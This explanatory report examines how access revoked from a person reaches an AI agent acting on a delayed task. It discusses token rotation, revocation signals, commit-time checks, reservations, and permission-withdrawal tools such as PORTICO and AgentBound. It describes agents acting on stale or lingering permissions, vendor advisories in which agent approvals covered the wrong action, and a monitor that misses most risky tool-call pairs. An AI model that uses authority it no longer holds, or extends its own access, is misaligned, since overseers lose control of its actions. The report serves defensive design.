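A check at renewal covers only the information the issuer has. If Dana's account is still active but she has lost write access to one repository, the issuer may reasonably renew her token because she can still use it elsewhere. The service then has to check the merge request against her current permissions, as GitHub probably does for user tokens. Neither the renewal check nor the permission check stops an agent that uses an app token.

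Some issuers use refresh-token rotation, replacing the refresh token each time an application uses it and rejecting the old one from then on. If a thief copies a refresh token, the thief and the agent will eventually both try to use it, and the issuer can respond by ending the whole authorization.

Rotating refresh tokens doesn't cut off Dana's agent after she is removed. The agent presents its newest refresh token on Friday, and the issuer replaces that token unless it also checks Dana's status. Rotation can also stop an agent when no one has been removed, because if two copies of the agent wake at the same time and send the same refresh token, the issuer may wrongly treat the second request as theft.

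### Revoking an application's tokens in bulk

Salesloft sells Drift, a chat tool that customers can connect to their Salesforce accounts through OAuth. Attackers stole the tokens for these connections and used them to copy customers' data from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

Once the tokens were revoked, Salesforce would reject them no matter who sent them, so nobody had to find the stolen copies first. But the revocation also disconnected customers who were using Drift legitimately. It applied only to tokens that Salesforce had issued, so Google had to separately revoke the Drift tokens that the attackers had used to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

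The attackers had access for at least ten days before anyone revoked the tokens' permissions. Revocation delay, as used here, starts only when someone withdraws a permission, so those days don't count. Faster revocation would have helped only after someone discovered the theft. Dana's case is easier in this respect because the company knows on Wednesday that her access should end.

### Sending a signal when access changes

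An identity provider can notify a service when something changes, so the service doesn't have to wait for a token to expire or keep checking it with the issuer. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, approved final specifications for this kind of notification between different companies' systems. Its Shared Signals Framework covers how one system, the transmitter, sends security events to another, the receiver. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what some of those events mean.

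Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, intend the events to cover both "human or robotic users". Two of them are especially relevant to Dana:

- A "session revoked" event can identify one session, or it can identify a user and apply to every session that matches. A service would still have to treat the agent's token as part of one of Dana's sessions. A company should test this, because a service might sign her out of its website and leave the agent connected.
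- A "token claims change" event reports that information in a particular token is out of date and supplies the new value. It could report that Dana's role has changed from writer to reader, for example.

An event can include both the time of the change and the time the transmitter created the message, so the receiver can compare the two to measure part of the delay. In the specification's sample messages, the two times are 168 seconds apart, but that gap is not evidence of the delay in real systems.

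A product can support CAEP without supporting all its events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for systems that exchange notices of revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance with company policy. A system doesn't have to support all three, and the profile doesn't cover changes to token claims. A company could therefore buy two compatible products and still have no signal for Dana's demotion.

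### Continuous access evaluation in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's version of this approach began with its email, file-sharing and Teams services. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra notifies subscribed services. The next time an application presents one of that user's tokens, the service rejects it, even if it hasn't expired, and sends the application back to Entra for a new one. Entra then reevaluates the user's access and prompts the user to sign in again. A scheduled agent has no user present to sign in, so its run should end at that point.

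In an example from Microsoft, Entra detects that a user's credentials have been stolen while an application's token is still valid for another 75 minutes. Continuous access evaluation can block the application before the token expires. It now also covers Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for storing and managing code. Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager, explains that access to Azure DevOps could previously last up to an hour after a company disabled someone's account.

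The delay depends on what changed:

| Change | Delay that Microsoft documents |
|---|---|
| The company disables or deletes an account, someone changes its password, or an administrator revokes all its refresh tokens | Intended to be near real time; up to 15 minutes |
| The user moves outside an allowed range of network addresses | Immediate, where the application and service support the check |
| An administrator changes group membership or an access policy | Up to a day; about two hours for some policy updates |
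| The company re-enables an account soon after disabling it | Typically 15 minutes in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange |
| A guest user's access changes | No immediate enforcement |

Dana's agent should lose access within minutes if the company disables her account, but it could keep access to a project until Thursday if the company removes her from the group that has that access. Microsoft recommends that administrators revoke the user's sessions when a group change has to take effect immediately. The limit on guest accounts also matters because a company might give contractors guest access.

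Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in sessions that support continuous access evaluation, because it relies on signals to end access. In other sessions, the default is one hour. Microsoft says longer-lived tokens make applications more stable without affecting security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good".

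Suppose d is 10 minutes and e is 5, as before. If the signal takes 15 minutes to arrive, the longest delay is 10 + 15 + 5 = 30 minutes. If the signal never arrives and the service makes no other check, the token's remaining life replaces the 15 minutes. With a 28-hour token, the longest delay is then 10 + 1,680 + 5 = 1,695 minutes, or 28 hours and 15 minutes. Dana's agent could keep acting until 16:15 on Thursday, though a proper check at renewal would stop it before Friday.

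### Slack's revocation event

According to Slack's *tokens_revoked event*, Slack notifies an application when one of its tokens is revoked, if the application has subscribed to the event. The message lists the user IDs for revoked user tokens and bot tokens separately. It doesn't include the tokens themselves, so the developer needs to store each token with its user and workspace IDs to know which tasks to stop.

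Slack has already revoked the token by this point, so the agent can't keep using it even if the event is lost. The event lets the application cancel Friday's task on Wednesday and notify someone. The event is less useful when Dana leaves only the private channel. Her token still works elsewhere in Slack, so an application that waits for a token revocation may never detect the change.

### When a signal gets lost

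Under the Shared Signals Framework, either the transmitter or the receiver can interrupt the stream of events. The OpenID Foundation says a transmitter should hold events while a stream is paused and send them later, but may drop some of them. The transmitter doesn't hold any events for a disabled stream. It can also pause, disable or delete a stream if the receiver has been inactive for too long.

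Suppose Dana's agent is itself the receiver and polls for events, meaning it asks the transmitter for them from time to time. The IETF's *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* allows the transmitter to discard undelivered events when a receiver hasn't polled for too long. If the agent sleeps from Monday to Friday, it might wake to find no events waiting and conclude that nothing had happened to Dana's access.

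When events are pushed to the receiver, a network failure can leave the transmitter without confirmation that an event arrived. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* lets developers decide whether to send the event again. The receiver should acknowledge an event as soon as it has validated and stored it, before acting on it, so an acknowledgement doesn't show that the receiver has blocked Dana's agent. If the receiver loses the event after acknowledging it, the transmitter may not send another copy. Receivers may also ignore events that aren't relevant to them.

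A stream that delivers no events may be broken, or there may have been no changes to report. The receiver can request a verification event to test whether messages are getting through. If the test succeeds on Friday, the stream is working then, but an event from Wednesday could still be missing.

A company can avoid some of these failures by having the service or the agent's platform receive the signals, since both keep running while the agent is paused. The receiver should save the revocation where a restart won't erase it. It also needs a way to recover from a missed event, such as checking Dana's current status with the identity provider.

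### Old copies of the permission list

A service can have a valid token and still make the wrong decision because its list of permissions is out of date. Large services keep copies of these lists on many servers so that they can check access quickly. Oso, which sells authorization software, points out that changes take time to spread through such a system. Microsoft says group changes can take up to a day to take effect because they have to be copied between Entra and its other services.

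Google built a system called Zanzibar to manage permissions for products including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system avoids the "new enemy" problem, in which a system applies old permissions to new content.

Suppose a company removes Dana from a private channel on Wednesday. On Thursday a colleague posts confidential plans there, knowing Dana is no longer a member. On Friday her agent asks to read the channel, and the request reaches a server whose member list dates from Tuesday. The server finds Dana on the list and gives the agent the plans. Dana is the "new enemy" because her colleague wrote the message after she lost access and reasonably expected she couldn't read it.

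Zanzibar prevents this with a marker called a zookie, which contains a timestamp. ByteByteGo's *How Google Manages Trillions of Authorizations with Zanzibar* explains that an application gets a zookie when it saves new content and stores the two together. When someone later asks to see the content, the application sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which must use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp. In the example, Thursday's message has a zookie from Thursday, so Zanzibar can't use Tuesday's member list.

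A zookie doesn't always require the latest permissions. A message from Monday has Monday's zookie, so Tuesday's list would be recent enough to check it against. This may be acceptable for reading, because Dana could already have read the message on Monday. It would be a poor rule for merging code, because a merge on Friday is a new change even if the pull request is old. Zanzibar therefore checks proposed content changes against its latest permissions and issues a new zookie if the change is allowed.

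*Zanzibar* describes this as respecting the causal order of users' actions. But it works only for changes that someone has entered into Zanzibar. If Dana's removal is recorded in the identity provider but not in the permission system, the latest list still includes her.

### Choosing between expiry, introspection and signals

The three approaches trade a shorter delay against different costs:

| Approach | Delay after the issuer learns of the change | Load | If the issuer is down |
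|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Up to the token's remaining life, if renewal checks the user's status | One renewal per token lifetime | The agent works until its token expires, then can't renew it |
| Introspection | Up to the age limit for saved replies | A lookup for each request, or one per token each time a saved reply runs out | The service has to refuse requests or rely on an old reply |
| Pushed signals | Often seconds or minutes; until the token expires if a signal is lost | One message per change to each receiver, plus upkeep of the streams | Existing tokens keep working, but new revocations may not arrive |

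Using tokens with very short lifetimes is the simplest way to reduce the delay, but it increases the load on the issuer and makes agents depend more on it. If 10,000 agents are constantly active, one-hour tokens require about 3 renewals per second, while five-minute tokens require about 33. A ten-minute outage at the issuer would interrupt every agent with a five-minute token, but only about a sixth of those with one-hour tokens. Microsoft says it tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

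Introspection can generate much more traffic. An agent that makes 600 requests in ten minutes needs 600 lookups if the service checks every time, or about 10 if it saves each reply for a minute. A service could use saved replies for harmless reads and check with the issuer again before a merge. Dana's task involves only one merge and one message, so checking before both would add at most two lookups.

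Signals are efficient because most people's access doesn't change on most days. But they are the hardest of the three to rely on alone, because a service that receives no signal can't tell whether one was lost or nobody's access changed. A company that uses them should still keep token lifetimes reasonably short and check the user's status at renewal. Then if a signal were lost on Wednesday, Dana's agent might keep its access for another hour, but it couldn't merge on Friday.

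## Checking authority when the action takes effect

Suppose Dana's agent uses an app token, so GitHub will accept its request whether or not she still has access. The agent wakes at 9:00 on Friday, spends 40 minutes updating the branch and running tests, and sends the merge request at 9:40:00. GitHub changes the code two seconds later. The developer could have the agent check Dana's access when she assigns the task, when it wakes, or right before it sends the request. The check could also happen at the commit point, just before GitHub changes the code.

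Whether each check stops the merge depends on when the company removes her:

| Time of the check | She loses access on Wednesday | She loses access at 9:20 on Friday | She loses access at 9:40:01 on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, when the task starts | Merge goes through | Merge goes through | Merge goes through |
| Friday 9:00, on waking | Merge stops | Merge goes through | Merge goes through |
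| Friday 9:40:00, before the tool call | Merge stops | Merge stops | Merge goes through |
| Friday 9:40:02, at the commit point | Merge stops | Merge stops | Merge stops |

Only a check made as the action takes effect works in all three cases. It still needs an up-to-date record, because a check at 9:40:02 against Tuesday's list of members would pass even if the user had lost access since then.

The earlier checks are worth keeping. Monday's check prevents Dana from assigning a merge she was never allowed to make, and a check at 9:00 saves 40 minutes of work on a merge that can't go ahead.

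*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) compares relying on an earlier approval with looking up current authority before each sensitive operation. The test included 112 operations whose authority was out of date, for example because someone had revoked it or changed the policy. The system that relied on earlier approvals rejected none of them, and the one that looked up current authority rejected all 112. The second system also completed all 16 tasks whose authority was still valid, and another 16 after refreshing old information. These were local tests with a fixed script, so they show that the lookup works as designed but not how often real agents need it.

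### Older rules for repeated checks

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "complete mediation" in their principles for secure computer systems. It requires a system to check every access to every object. They were wary of saving the results of checks for speed, because those results would need updating whenever a person's authority changed.

In Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model (2004), a system can keep checking a person's rights while they use a resource, and end the use if those rights change. This suits activities that last a while, such as a remote session. But a merge takes effect at a single moment, so GitHub can't stop it halfway, and the last useful check comes right before it.

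*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) builds on usage control and gives the example of a trading agent. The system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's permissions and queues it. Before a worker program submits the order, the agent's trading limit falls and the permissions move to version 42. The worker will reject the order if it compares the version numbers, but will submit it if it relies on the earlier approval. In a prototype, a local gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker, but Shajari did not test the stronger guarantee that a real broker would need to provide.

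### What a complete justification contains

Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter action-time check called commit-time authorization. A service may carry out an action only if at least one complete justification for that exact action is valid at the commit point. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence, which would apply to Dana's merge roughly as follows:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Dana's merge |
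|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with authority has approved this action and hasn't withdrawn the approval | Dana's instruction to merge this pull request |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval are still true | Dana can still write to the repository, and the code hasn't changed |
| Dependency | Any work that had to come first is complete | The tests have passed |
| Binding | The request matches what the person approved | The repository, pull request, operation and commit are the same |
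| Eligibility | The route the action is taking is still open | Nobody has cancelled Friday's run |

A policy must always require a grant and a binding. Whether it requires the other three depends on the action.

Listing the evidence separately helps because Dana can lose her authority in different ways. If she withdraws her consent, the grant is no longer valid, even though she can still write to the repository. The company could also remove her, in which case the premise that she has access is no longer true, even though nobody cancelled her instruction.

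If the company revokes her write access on Wednesday and restores it on Thursday, a premise that only requires current write access passes on Friday. A stricter premise could include a version number that increases every time her access changes. Monday's instruction would then fail on Friday, and someone would have to renew it.

The binding prevents a different error. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a request changes ticket 99 but its only approval is for ticket 42. Checking for recent changes wouldn't catch this, because the approval is still valid and neither ticket has changed. The service has to compare the request with the approval.

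The evidence may come from several systems. The company's approval service might hold the grant, GitHub has the current commit, and the agent's platform records whether someone cancelled the run. The agent can specify which justifications to use, but it can't supply the evidence itself. A trusted program called an adapter collects signed statements directly from each system.

### Two invalid approvals that look valid together

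Checking that each kind of evidence exists somewhere is not enough. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this with a ticket whose version number increases with every edit:

1. A manager gives approval 3 for a change while the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. A manager gives approval 4 for the change at version 8, and then withdraws it.
4. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

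Neither approval now permits the change. Approval 3 is active but applies to an old version of the ticket. Approval 4, which covers the current version, is no longer active.

A program that works through a checklist could still allow the action. It checks for an active approval and finds approval 3, then checks for evidence matching version 8 and finds the evidence issued with approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, but no manager has an active approval for version 8.

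Commit-time authorization prevents this by having every signed statement name the justification it belongs to. The service accepts the statements only if they all name the same one. In logical notation, where J is a justification and s is a required piece of evidence:

- Commit-time authorization requires ∃J ∀s: there is one justification in which every required piece is valid.
- The faulty checklist requires ∀s ∃J: for every required piece, there is some justification in which it is valid.

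The same mistake could happen with Dana's merge. Suppose her colleague Sam also asked for the merge but has since cancelled his request. A checklist would allow the merge because Dana's request is active and Sam, who is also listed as a requester, has write access, even though neither of them can authorise it.

If Sam's request is still active and he has write access, the merge can go ahead on the basis of his request, even though Dana's failed.

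Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in constructed cases. It is most likely in systems that collect evidence from several places, and companies may well build such systems as they add approval services to their agents.

### How the check runs

Santos-Grueiro's program for checking justifications is called CommitGate. When an agent proposes an action, CommitGate follows these steps:

1. It takes the exact action and a list of possible justifications, in an order set by the adapter.
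2. It checks whether the next justification contains every piece of evidence the policy requires. If something is missing, it notes this and moves on.
3. It looks up the current state of each fact. It also checks the signatures, whether each statement comes from a system trusted to make it, and whether all the statements name the same justification.
4. If everything is valid, it passes the action to the service, which repeats the check and makes the change in one indivisible operation.
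5. If no justification works, it refuses the action. It reports missing evidence if any justification was incomplete or the list was empty, and otherwise reports that the evidence was invalid.

The service has to repeat the check because CommitGate's answer can be out of date by the time the request arrives. Suppose CommitGate approves the merge at 9:40:00 and the company revokes Dana's access at 9:40:01. If the service relies on that approval, it makes the change at 9:40:02 without valid authority.

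A service that stores both the approval and the code can prevent this by locking the relevant records before it checks them and releasing them only after it makes the change. If Dana's removal arrives before the lock, the service refuses the merge. If the removal arrives while the records are locked, it has to wait until the merge is done, so the merge is still authorised when it takes effect.

The service should also recheck every justification on the list, not only the one CommitGate selected. Otherwise it might refuse a merge because Dana's request had just become invalid, even though Sam's was still valid.

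In tests on three small services, Santos-Grueiro gave each method 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions. Every method allowed all the authorised actions. With no check, all the unauthorised actions also went through. Rechecking the resource before the write stopped only three, and failed whenever authority ended after an earlier check had passed. Checking inside the write stopped all 12.

The services did equally well when they ran the full check themselves, without CommitGate. The security comes from doing the check and the write together. CommitGate mainly saves developers from building the same logic into every service.

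### When another service holds the approval

GitHub can lock its own records while it merges code, but not those in the company's approval service. Even if GitHub checked Dana's authority with that service immediately before merging, her authority could change before the merge finished.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a short-lived permit that can be used once. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation for the exact action, including the expected version of the resource. The service making the change then checks the reservation and marks it as used in the same operation as the write. GitHub doesn't offer reservations, so Dana's merge could use one only if GitHub added them.

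A reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it has ended. If its lifetime is τ and each service's clock may differ from the true time by up to ε, the longest possible delay is:

τ + 2ε

The extra 2ε covers the worst combination of clock errors. If the approval service's clock is fast by ε, the service sets the expiry time ε too late. If the other service's clock is slow by ε, that service recognises the expiry another ε late.

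With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to within 0.1 seconds, the limit is 10.2 seconds. If the approval service issues the reservation at 9:40:00 and the company removes Dana at 9:40:01, the merge could still succeed until just after 9:40:10. Revocation still isn't immediate, but this is much better than relying on Monday's approval.

Santos-Grueiro compared reservations with simpler checks in 300 test runs, keeping the ticket itself unchanged. One of these checks was If-Match, a standard web feature that tells a service to make a change only if the resource is still at the expected version.

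| Method | Approval ends before the check | Approval ends after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Unauthorised change | Unauthorised change |
| If-Match | Unauthorised change | Unauthorised change |
| Client rereads both services before writing | Refused | Unauthorised change |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

In these runs, every approval ended before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only with a simulated clock. A reservation issued at tick 10 and due to expire at tick 12 still worked after someone revoked the approval at tick 11, but the service refused it at tick 13.

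Shorter reservations reduce this risk, but more of them expire before the agent can use them. With 16 workers sharing one client program, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program and changed different records from the others, about 96% finished in that time, and at least 99.69% finished within 300 milliseconds. Services communicating over the public internet would probably need longer.

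A longer reservation doesn't help when several agents try to change the same record. In each group of 16 such requests, only one succeeded, because it changed the version number that the other 15 relied on. For Dana's merge, it would be better to track the pull request's version than the whole repository's, since unrelated work would otherwise invalidate her approval.

### What immediate revocation would need

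To revoke access immediately, the approval service must be able to cancel a reservation it has already issued. It would have to send the cancellation to the service making the change and wait for confirmation before reporting to the administrator that Dana's access had ended. Alternatively, both services could use one coordinated operation that makes the change only if the approval is still valid. Either arrangement makes the services more dependent on each other.

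*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes two cutoffs for revocation. Under the simpler rule, a revocation stops an action only if the revocation arrives before the system admits the action. Under the stricter rule, the action carries the version number of the authority the system checked, and a final guard compares it with the current version number immediately before the action takes effect. All the gateways have to agree on the order of revocations and actions, or one could allow an action that another has already rejected.

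The service making the change can also store the lowest version number it will accept. In Zhu and Wang's reference program, raising that number blocks later actions that rely on older authority. The program runs without any real cloud service, so it tests the logic but not whether a company could persuade its suppliers to adopt the approach.

Immediate revocation doesn't undo an action that has already taken effect. If GitHub merged the code one millisecond before Dana's removal, the merge was authorised, and the company would have to reverse it separately.

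### Approval failures in released products

To find out whether products make these mistakes, Santos-Grueiro examined security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, which let AI agents run commands on a user's behalf. Seventeen advisories met the study's criteria, and the vendors had fixed all the problems.

In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. Cursor, for example, showed users a command but hid its arguments, which can change what a command does. Claude Code users could approve a specific version of a plugin but get the latest code from a branch with the same name.

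In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In the case most like Dana's, OpenClaw queued an action and carried it out after the policy had become stricter. The fix checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the queued action to another machine, but that machine runs it slightly later, which leaves a shorter gap in which the policy could change.

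The numbers don't indicate how common these failures are, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and the study includes only publicly disclosed problems that vendors had fixed. None of the five changes involved a person losing their own access. An older flaw in Jenkins, which automates software builds, is closer to that case because it let a user rerun a script after an administrator had revoked the script's approval.

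Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and OpenHands, a coding agent. LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting actions by their position in a list. OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rereads the approval policy or checks other systems when an action runs.

In a scripted LangChain test, all 14 attempted writes went through, eight of them without authority. With checks added to LangChain and the ticket service, the system refused six attempts before they reached the service and three more at the service. One of those three had lost its approval after passing the earlier check. Every write with a current approval for that exact action still went through.

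Other products recheck some of the evidence. OpenAI's toolkit for agents ties each approval to a particular call and its arguments, and looks up the approval when the call runs. This should prevent an agent from using an approval for a different request, but it wouldn't necessarily detect that the approver had since left the company.

### What the check costs

CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time to approve a request. The complete process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds on a desktop computer and cloud servers, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average.

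These figures come from a comparison with a simpler program that checked the same evidence and used the same reservations, so they don't measure the overhead of adding a check where there was none. A write with a reservation needs three network calls, while an unchecked write could need only one. The extra calls would hardly matter for Dana's single merge, but they might for an agent making thousands of small changes.

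Most of the work is deciding what to check. The LangChain integration took only 187 lines of code, but somebody had to list the facts each approval depended on. An overly broad list causes unnecessary refusals. In one test by Santos-Grueiro, the system refused all nine harmless changes when version counters covered a whole service, but allowed all nine when the counters covered only the facts relevant to each action.

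### What the guarantee assumes

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify that the method works in a formal model. The proofs depend on assumptions that a company would have to make true in practice.

Every protected action has to pass through the check. If Dana's agent also has a deploy key that can write directly to the repository, the agent can bypass the check. The service must also check the evidence and make the change in one operation.

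The systems supplying the evidence have to be trustworthy and accurate, because a signed statement can still be wrong. If the identity provider reports that Dana is an active employee because nobody recorded her departure, CommitGate will accept the report. The systems must also give every justification a unique identifier, or statements from different approvals could again appear to belong together.

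Finally, the policy has to include every condition that matters. If it requires an approved pull request and passing tests but doesn't require Dana to still have access, the merge satisfies the policy even after she leaves. This may be the hardest assumption for companies adopting the method to meet, because no one wrote down that Dana must still belong on the project.

Even a perfect check controls only whether an action goes through, not how the agent reacts to a refusal. Santos-Grueiro also tested that reaction with five language models.

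### Withdrawing access when part of a task ends

An agent can also keep permissions it no longer needs while it continues its task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws temporary permissions when the agent finishes the part of the task that required them.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When it needs to edit a second file, it asks PORTICO for permission. PORTICO checks the request against rules written before the task began, then gives the agent a temporary handle for that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle and rejects any attempt to use it again.

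The agent can't extend its own access by claiming it hasn't finished, because PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as a test result from a program PORTICO launched or a revocation from an authenticated user.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. In one test, both completed all ten tasks. When the agent later tried to reuse a permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed them all. In another test, the version without revocation carried out all six forbidden writes, while PORTICO carried out none. The designs nearly guarantee these results, so they are better evidence that PORTICO works correctly than that agents often misuse old permissions.

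PORTICO also made some legitimate work harder. With it, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs in a set of coding tasks, compared with 180 under a fixed list of broader permissions. In further tests, the agent completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO, compared with all 42 under the version that never withdrew permissions. Some tasks failed because PORTICO withdrew access too early and the agent had no approved way to get it back.

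Withdrawing access at the end of a subtask wouldn't help with Dana's task, because the merge is still unfinished on Wednesday. PORTICO would need to receive her removal as a revocation event. But it could withhold permission to merge on Monday and have the agent request it on Friday. The rules for granting the request could require Dana to have access at that time.

PORTICO handled requests one at a time in these tests. If an agent can send several at once, the system has to check each handle again right before the action takes effect. Otherwise an action could pass its check, lose its permission while waiting, and still go through.

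### Shortening the gap between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong, whose 66 tasks involve content that can change between tool calls, tested three defences on this set, which they call TOCTOU-Bench:

- Rewriting the user's request to encourage safer plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference plans, but only 14% in plans made by the agent.
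- A single tool that checks and acts in one operation, their most effective remedy, shortened the gap between the two.

Using all three reduced the share of completed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The remaining gap averaged 0.08 seconds.

The 12% may understate the problem. The researchers had judged by hand that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable, and a monitor that detects 14% of those would flag about 12% of all the tasks. If the starting figure came from such a monitor, the fall from 12% to 8% means the monitor raised fewer alarms, but the agent may not have become safer by the same amount.

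The shorter gap is stronger evidence. The method would also be easy to apply to Dana's merge, since a developer could replace the separate tools for checking access and merging code with one that does both. At the earlier rate of one change per person per year, the chance of a change during a 0.08-second gap is about 1 in 400 million.

For a single merge, checking authority immediately before the request protects almost as well as checking at the commit point. The difference matters more if requests wait in a queue, if a service handles a very large number of them, or if someone can time an action to fall between the check and the commit.

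### When the approval service is unavailable

If the agent can't confirm Dana's access on Friday, it must either refuse the merge, which is called failing closed, or go ahead without knowing. The drawback of failing closed is that a fault in the approval service stops legitimate work, even if GitHub is running normally.

The problem grows with the number of systems involved. Suppose an action needs evidence from five systems that fail independently, each available 99.9% of the time. All five are available about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995), so about five in every 1,000 actions fail on the first attempt. Santos-Grueiro didn't test outages in the systems that issue approvals.

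For Dana's task, refusing to merge during an outage is the better choice. A merge planned for Friday can usually wait an hour, while an unauthorised merge could put unwanted code into a product. Allowing merges during outages would also give someone who had lost access a reason to cause one.

Refusing an urgent action, such as shutting down a faulty machine or undoing a harmful software release, could do more damage than acting on an approval that is a few minutes old. A company could allow these actions during an outage, but it should decide which ones beforehand and limit how old the approval can be. The agent shouldn't decide this itself when a check fails.

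When a request fails, the error should show whether the approval service is down or Dana has lost her access. If the service is down, the agent can try again later with a new check. If Dana has lost her access, retrying won't help, and someone who currently has authority needs to decide. A failed check should never cause the agent to switch to a more powerful credential.

### What to do with an ordinary API

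Most companies can't change how GitHub or Slack processes a request and can only use the commands each service offers through its API. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) acknowledges that a final check before calling an outside service can't rule out a change between the check and the write, unless the service supports conditional updates or transactions.

Even a carefully designed agent platform is limited in what it can guarantee. *AID-Guard* (2026) describes a system that rechecks authority when it submits an action. A revocation that arrives after submission prevents later actions but doesn't cancel the request already sent. The system's method for retrying safely also excludes services that can neither check and write in a single operation nor reliably recognise a repeated request.

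A company can still reduce the risk considerably with the features that ordinary services provide.

The simplest step, as before, is to merge with Dana's own user token where possible, so that GitHub checks her permissions itself.

If the agent must use an app token, the same tool should check Dana's access and then immediately send the request. It should repeat the check before every retry, because a request that failed at 9:40 might succeed at 11:00, after she has been removed.

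The agent should also use any conditions the API supports. For example, when it asks GitHub to merge a pull request, it can include the identifier of the commit it expects, and GitHub will reject the request if someone has added new code. This protects against changes to the pull request but not Dana's loss of access.

Sometimes a company can have the service that makes the change enforce its approval. GitHub lets companies require certain status checks to pass before anyone merges code into a protected branch. The company could add a check of Dana's authority that fails when she leaves. GitHub would then block the merge even if the agent never checked her authority, unless the agent's account was allowed to bypass the rule. Someone would still have to keep the status up to date.

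For more sensitive actions, a company can make its own gateway the only program with a credential for the service. The gateway can process revocations and requests in a strict order, so it never sends a request on Dana's behalf after recording that she has lost access. It can't recall a request it has already sent.

The gateway should record each action before sending it, because it might crash before receiving an answer. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) gives every permitted action one of three states: issued, prepared or committed. Someone can revoke the permission only while the action is in the issued state. Once the action is prepared, the system keeps the same identifier for it through any recovery, so that it doesn't perform the action twice. This works only if the service recognises the identifier.

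Finally, the tool can check Dana's access again after the service responds. If she lost it during the request, the tool should alert someone who can decide whether to reverse the action. A team can usually undo a merge before releasing the software, but people may read a message in a private Slack channel before anyone deletes it.

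## What a sleeping or scheduled agent should do when it wakes

Dana's agent has nothing to do between Monday and Friday, so it doesn't need a working credential during that time, only a record that it may start on Friday. If the company keeps that record separate from the credential, the agent's platform has to issue a credential before the agent can act, which is a good time to recheck Dana's access. This works whether the agent sleeps and resumes from its notes or starts afresh on a schedule.

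### A grant that can't act on its own

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, published in June 2026, builds this separation into a framework called AgentBound. The person who deploys an agent signs a standing grant, a long-lived record that the agent may start certain runs. The agent can't use this grant to do anything on GitHub or Slack. When a run is due, AgentBound uses the grant to create a short-lived run credential that covers only that run. The paper calls these "standing delegation" and "task delegation".

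| | Standing grant | Run credential |
|---|---|---|
| When AgentBound would create it for Dana | Monday, when she approves the task | Friday, when the run starts |
| What it contains | The agent's identity, the widest scope allowed, the schedule, a final expiry date and the owner's signature | A task identifier, a scope within the grant's, the time of issue, a short expiry time and a reference to the owner's current rules |
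| What a thief could do with it | Nothing directly on GitHub or Slack | Act within its scope until it expires |

The owner writes and signs the rules, which AgentBound calls a constitution. AgentBound fetches the latest version before each run. If Dana adds a rule on Wednesday that a colleague must review every merge, Friday's run follows it even though she approved the task on Monday.

AgentBound is still a proposal. It specifies the records and how to combine decisions from different authorities, but it reports no experiments, and its code is to be released later. Its planned benchmark has five groups of test scenarios, none specifically about standing grants or changes between runs.

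AgentBound bases Friday's credential on the grant and the owner's current rules, but the paper doesn't describe a check on whether the owner still has her own access. If the company removes Dana's access on Wednesday and nobody revokes the grant, AgentBound would still issue the credential on Friday, because the grant would still be live and the rules unchanged, both signed by Dana.

AgentBound's audit records wouldn't reveal the mistake. AgentBound creates a signed receipt for each action so that an auditor can repeat the decision later, but the auditor would get the same wrong answer because Dana's access was never one of the inputs. The paper leaves rules shared between several parties, such as the businesses that deploy agents and their regulators, for future work.

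### What to check before issuing the credential

A company can keep AgentBound's separation and add the missing check. The agent's platform should run the procedure, because if the language model ran it, the model could skip a step. For Dana's task, it would go like this:

1. The platform looks up the grant. It confirms that nobody has revoked it, that it hasn't expired, and that Friday's run hasn't already happened.
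2. It asks the identity provider whether Dana's account is active.
3. It asks GitHub whether Dana can write to this repository, and Slack whether she is still in this channel. It also compares the version number of her access with the one saved in the grant.
4. It issues a credential limited to what the grant, Dana's current rights, the app's rights and company policy all allow.
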